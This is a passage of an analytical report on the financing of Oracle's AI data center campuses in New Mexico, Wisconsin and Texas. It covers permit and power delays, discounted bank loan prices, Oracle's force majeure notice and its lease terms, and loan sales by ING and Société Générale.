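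The campus also needs an air-quality permit. D'Ammassa's *Project Jupiter air permit hearing set for October in Sunland Park* (2026) reports expected greenhouse gas emissions of 10.1 million tons a year, about twice Albuquerque's, and strong opposition from lawmakers and community groups. In early September, the state's attorney general, Raúl Torrez, backed two emergency petitions to the New Mexico Supreme Court, arguing that state agencies had cut corners to accommodate the project, according to Lopez's *New Mexico DOJ files support for Project Jupiter permit petitions* (2026).

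On September 17, the New Mexico Supreme Court voted unanimously to lift a stay on Project Jupiter's air permit and rejected an environmental group's challenge, as Salas reported in *NM Supreme Court lifts stay on Project Jupiter permit* (2026). But the pipeline still had no route across state land.

Construction had continued in the meantime. In July Oracle said that nearly 700 New Mexico residents were working on the site and that the project had produced almost $80 million in state and local tax revenue. These figures come from a company press release meant to win local support, but they suggest that the site had not run out of money.

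### What a price of 90 cents means

About 20 banks had provided the New Mexico loan in November 2025, planning to resell much of it. By September 18, 2026, the wider sale had stalled and banks were quoting 89 to 91 cents on the dollar, according to 高's article *甲骨文180亿AI贷款折价滞销，AI融资链压力浮现* on the Chinese financial site Wallstreetcn. Those prices imply a paper loss of $1.6 billion to $2 billion on the full $18 billion loan. If 20 banks held equal shares, each would have a paper loss of $80 million to $100 million, several times the fees an underwriter might earn on a share that size.

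The banks haven't necessarily lost that much. A quote is a price at which a bank says it would trade, often for a small piece of the loan, and the published range doesn't show whether anyone bought at 89 or 91. A seller trying to place a billion dollars of the debt at once would probably get less, while a bank that never sells may be repaid in full. Under US accounting rules, a bank that plans to keep a loan generally records it at the amount it lent, minus an allowance for expected losses, but a bank that has decided to sell must record a loss immediately if the market price is lower.

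The banks committed $18 billion, but the borrower draws it in stages, and how much it had drawn by September is not public. This also makes any loss harder to calculate, because in the US loan market a discount normally applies to the undrawn part as well. Suppose a bank has committed $100 million, has lent $40 million and sells its whole position at 90 cents on the dollar. The buyer pays $36 million for the money already lent, minus $6 million to compensate for having to lend the other $60 million later at full value. The bank receives $30 million for the $40 million it has lent. Its $10 million loss is 10 percent of its commitment but a quarter of the cash it has lent.

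If the quoted discount applied only to drawn money, the same bank would lose $4 million. The estimate of $1.6 billion to $2 billion therefore assumes the discount applies to the full commitment.

The New Mexico loan pays a floating rate, so its interest rises with the market, and rising interest rates can't explain its low price. They can sharply reduce the price of a long-term bond with fixed payments, such as Oracle's bonds due in 2055, which were trading at 77 cents on the dollar in late September, according to Peck (2026), in *The AI borrowing binge is back in the spotlight*. The loan's price of 90 cents means buyers wanted a much larger margin than the 2.5 points they would have accepted a year earlier. Assuming the loan was fully drawn and SOFR stayed near 4 percent, a buyer at 90 cents would earn about 10.4 percent a year if the borrower repaid in November 2029, or 9 percent if it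 used both extensions.

Some of that extra return was for risks unrelated to New Mexico. S&P had downgraded Oracle in July. 高 also cited a Financial Times report on an internal OpenAI presentation from the same month. OpenAI expected to spend $278 billion more cash than it took in between 2026 and 2030, even if its annual revenue grew from $36 billion to $350 billion. That shortfall is a risk for every Oracle campus that serves OpenAI. The September price therefore doesn't show how much of the discount came from the missing gas.

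### The force majeure notice

On September 24, news broke that Oracle had sent a force majeure notice to the developer, a unit of Blue Owl, over possible delays in getting power to the site. Such a notice states that events outside a party's control may excuse or delay its contractual duties. Oracle's shares fell about 4 percent.

Oracle doesn't seem able to use force majeure to get out of its lease, as companies often do with contracts. BNN Bloomberg's *Oracle triggers ‘force majeure’ on data centre project over power delays* (2026), a Reuters article, cited an unnamed person who said Oracle could not terminate the lease under any circumstances and was responsible for the project's debt costs. Mark (2026), in *$ORCL’s New Mexico Data Center Lease has “Hell-or-High-Water” Terms*, a blog summary of a Wall Street Journal report, added that Oracle must pay rent whether or not the site has power.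 Lawyers call this a "hell-or-high-water" lease, which is about the strongest promise a tenant can give a lender.

According to Reuters' source, the notice would delay the date on which Oracle starts paying a higher rent. Oracle pays a lower rent during development, which gives Blue Owl a 9 percent yearly return on its roughly $3 billion of equity. Blue Owl expects about 11 percent after completion. The higher rent would still run for its full planned length.

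On these figures, Blue Owl's return would rise from $270 million a year to $330 million at completion, so each month of delay would postpone about $5 million of Blue Owl's return. Interest on the loan is about $98 million a month if the borrower has drawn all $18 billion. If the source is right, Oracle has to cover that interest throughout any delay.

The source knew Blue Owl's expected returns in detail, so they may have been close to the company and had reason to reassure its investors. The lease is private, but Blue Owl said on the record that the notice "does not change the financial commitments to this multi-year project," which fits the source's account.

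Oracle might also struggle to win a dispute over the notice. According to the same source, the contract made Oracle responsible for securing power. Five months after the banks made the loan, Oracle chose to redesign the power plant. Blue Owl could argue that Oracle controlled some of the delay, though Oracle could reply that it did not control the state land commissioner, whose first refusal came before the redesign.

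Oracle maintained that the campus was on schedule. On September 10, two weeks before news of the notice, it told investors that the project was "definitely on track," according to Ehsan, and on the day of the news it said the project "remains on our planned schedule." The notice doesn't necessarily contradict this, because contracts often require a party to give notice soon after a problem arises or lose the right to rely on it. A careful tenant might send one while still expecting to open in 2028. Peck quotes a milder criticism from RBC Capital Markets, that the notice "signals the company's own risk assessment has shifted enough to warrant legal cover."

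Johnathan Owen, a portfolio manager at TwentyFour Asset Management, told Axios that a company wouldn't want to make lease payments on a project that doesn't exist yet and earns it nothing. Postponing rent would help holders of Oracle's own bonds but hurt lenders to a campus who are waiting for that rent. Spreads on bonds for other data centers leased to Oracle widened sharply on the morning of September 24, then partly recovered by the end of the day, which suggests that investors first feared Oracle might postpone rent there too and then became less worried.

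Shareholders, meanwhile, feared that Oracle would have to wait longer to turn part of its backlog into revenue, according to KeyBanc analyst Jackson Ader, cited in *Oracle issues 'force majeure' notice to developer of New Mexico data center* (Wheatley, 2026). Ader thought similar problems might spread to other cloud companies but would hurt Oracle more because it had less cash.

The gas supply did not improve in the following weeks. Bowling's *New Mexico AG challenges federal commission’s review* (2026) reported that in October New Mexico's attorney general called the federal review of the pipeline "inadequate." Gentin's *Oracle to consider delivering natural gas by truck to Project Jupiter* (2026) reported that Oracle had begun considering trucking in gas. Trucks might bring enough to start up a few buildings, but by a rough calculation the full 2.45 gigawatts would need several hundred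 tanker loads of liquefied gas a day.

In early November, the developers joined the state in asking to postpone a public hearing on the air permit. This was the first time they had wanted to slow the permit down, and the finished buildings still had no power, according to Gentin's *State, developers ask to delay public hearing on Project Jupiter air quality permit* (2026). Opening in 2028 is still possible, but Oracle's claim to be on schedule had become less believable since September.

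### Wisconsin and Texas

Power is reportedly also the problem at Lighthouse, the Wisconsin campus. Morgan Stanley's analysts expected approvals for its power lines to delay completion until mid-2028. That would still meet the 2028 completion date Vantage gave when it announced the campus, so the analysts were presumably measuring the delay against an earlier date in Oracle's own plans.

They argued that late buildings delay Oracle's income as well as its spending. OpenAI's contract averages $60 billion a year for up to 4.5 gigawatts, or about $13 billion a year per gigawatt. Lighthouse will have close to a gigawatt, so each month's delay to the whole campus would postpone a little over $1 billion of revenue. But Oracle also has little reason to buy chips for a building that can't run them, and the computing equipment for a gigawatt costs around $20 billion, judging by the gap between the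 two cost estimates for Frontier.

A six-month delay could therefore postpone $6 billion to $7 billion of revenue and up to $20 billion of spending. Oracle's free cash flow would look better at first, especially if Oracle had planned to buy the chips itself rather than have customers supply them. It would look worse later, when Oracle was counting on the revenue. S&P's investment-grade rating of Oracle and the company's free cash flow target for fiscal 2029 both depend on that later cash. If several campuses opened six months late, much of it would arrive after the fiscal year ended in May 2029.

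The timing also matters to the Vantage lenders, whose loans first come due in late 2029 or 2030. If Lighthouse opens in mid-2028, the borrower will have one and a half to two years of full operation to show new lenders before it needs to refinance or extend. Another year's delay would cut that to between six months and a year. The two extensions would give the borrower more time, but the original lenders would wait longer to be repaid.

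Frontier, in Texas, has attracted much less attention. The Financial Times report relayed by 星島日報 mentions power and permit delays only in New Mexico. Vantage was still adding buildings at Frontier in 2026, when Texas records listed the $1.3 billion fourth building. Frontier has no known dispute over power, and its lenders seem to be exposed mainly to Oracle and OpenAI. A much higher price for the Texas loan than for the Wisconsin one would help show how much of the discount comes from delays, but the reported price, "above 90 cents," covers both loans and is too vague to reveal any difference.

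### ING's auction and Société Générale's sale

On November 5, Bloomberg reported that a bank was auctioning about $500 million of data center loans. An updated version of the story, citing unnamed people, identified the bank as the Dutch lender ING, which has not confirmed the report. In this kind of auction, the seller sends out a list of loans and buyers submit sealed bids by a deadline, which in this case was November 19. According to International Business Times' *ING Is Reportedly Selling $500 Million In Data Center Loans* (2026), each offer had to be at least $10 million, and although banks routinely sell loans, offering a large group made up entirely of data center debt is unusual.

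The list had 12 loans, so the average piece was about $42 million. The borrowers included the data center companies CyrusOne, EdgeConneX and Vantage. The Vantage loan may not be part of the $38 billion, because Vantage has campuses besides Frontier and Lighthouse and the reports don't show which one ING had financed.

The piece of the New Mexico loan was only $25 million, or about 0.14 percent of the total. At 85 cents on the dollar, ING would lose $3.75 million on it, a trivial sum for a large bank. But other lenders might have to consider the price, because $25 million is still a substantial position and bidders had to commit money. Ehsan called it the first debt linked to Stargate to face an open price test. That may be true of Stargate's bank loans, but the bonds for Oracle's Michigan campus had been trading since the spring and were at about 95 cents in late July.

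No result from the auction appears to have been published. ING may have sold all of the loans, sold some of them or rejected the bids. Sealed bids are private, and a seller disappointed by the prices would have no reason to publicize them. The 85 cents on the dollar that the Financial Times reported was an estimate made before the deadline, not a confirmed sale price.

The French bank Société Générale, which had joined both of JPMorgan's loans by October 2025, was trying to sell about $300 million of the Lighthouse and Frontier debt. If it sold the whole amount at 90 cents on the dollar, it would lose $30 million.

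| Loan | When | Price in cents on the dollar | Kind of price | Discount if applied to the full loan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New Mexico, $18 billion | September 18 | 89 to 91 | Banks' quotes | $1.6 billion to $2.0 billion |
| New Mexico, $18 billion | Mid-November | About 85 | Estimate before bids were due | About $2.7 billion |
| Texas and Wisconsin, $38 billion | Mid-November | Above 90 | Quotes | Less than $3.8 billion |

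The Vantage loans have probably fallen by several cents since April, when the banks were offering small buyers an upfront fee of 1 percent, equivalent to a price of 99. "Above 90" could also mean 98, so the loans may have lost much less than the table allows. But sellers usually like to advertise a strong price, and would probably have mentioned a price of 98.

Oracle's weaker credit accounts for only part of these discounts. In early November, its new three-year notes paid 7 percent and its five-year notes paid 7.45 percent. With SOFR at about 4 percent, a fully drawn Vantage or New Mexico loan would match those returns at a price between 96 and 99 cents, depending on when the borrower repaid. A New Mexico price of 85 is at least 11 cents lower. That difference has to compensate buyers for every other way a loan to the campus differs from a loan to Oracle, including the missing power, the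 duty to fund future construction bills and the difficulty of reselling. The Vantage loans share the last two problems, so the gap between their price and New Mexico's, at least 5 cents or so, is a reasonable first estimate of how much the power delay lowers the price. The estimate is rough because neither price comes from a completed sale.

People familiar with the sales told the Financial Times that the banks were managing their portfolios, not trying to get rid of bad loans. That is plausible for ING, whose list covered many borrowers, and for Société Générale, which had much more data center debt than it was selling. The News International's *SocGen announces AI slowdown* (2026), which summarizes a Reuters article, reported that Société Générale had provided €7.2 billion of data center financing in 2026 and sold more than half of it to investors. A $300 million sale is about 4 percent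 of that year's lending.

Still, a bank that only wanted to make room for new loans would normally sell those that fetched close to full price. Accepting a loss of 5 or 10 cents suggests the bank wanted to reduce this particular exposure. The sales had been going on for months, but 星島日報 reported that banks were hurrying to finish before the end of the year because the Democrats' large gains in the midterm elections had raised fears of tighter rules for data centers. The Bank of England and the European Central Bank had also begun examining banks' data center loans, giving banks another reason to shrink their holdings before supervisors ask about them.

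### Did a shortage of money delay any campus?

The banks had committed $18 billion to Project Jupiter before the worst of the permit trouble began, and builders finished some of the buildings while the banks were struggling to sell the loan more widely. The campus lacks gas. Lighthouse's reported delay comes from approvals for power lines. The underwriting worked as intended at both sites, with the banks holding the unsold debt while construction continued.

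Financing played a larger part in Abilene and Michigan. In Abilene, financing talks were one reported reason Oracle and OpenAI gave up the expansion. In Michigan, the lenders' demands may have added months. These cases show that lenders' doubts can cause Oracle to lose a site or make one more expensive. None of the reporting describes a Stargate campus where builders stopped work because a bank would not pay.

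However, the two problems are harder to separate than this suggests. In Wisconsin, Oracle's credit rating is an obstacle to getting power because of the collateral state rules require. In New Mexico, a cheaper solution to the gas problem might be easier to find if Oracle had more cash to spend on alternatives.

Delays also reduce the money available for other campuses. If the New Mexico campus opens a year late, its banks may have to wait another year for bonds to replace their loan. Until then, up to $18 billion of Oracle-linked debt will count against their exposure limits. They could make room for new lending by selling the loan at 85 cents on the dollar, but many would rather keep it and turn down the next loan.

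Société Générale had already said at the start of December that it would tighten its criteria for data center loans because it expected the industry's expansion to slow. Anne-Christine Champion, co-head of its investment banking division, said of the slowdown, "we don't see it yet fully, but we expect it."
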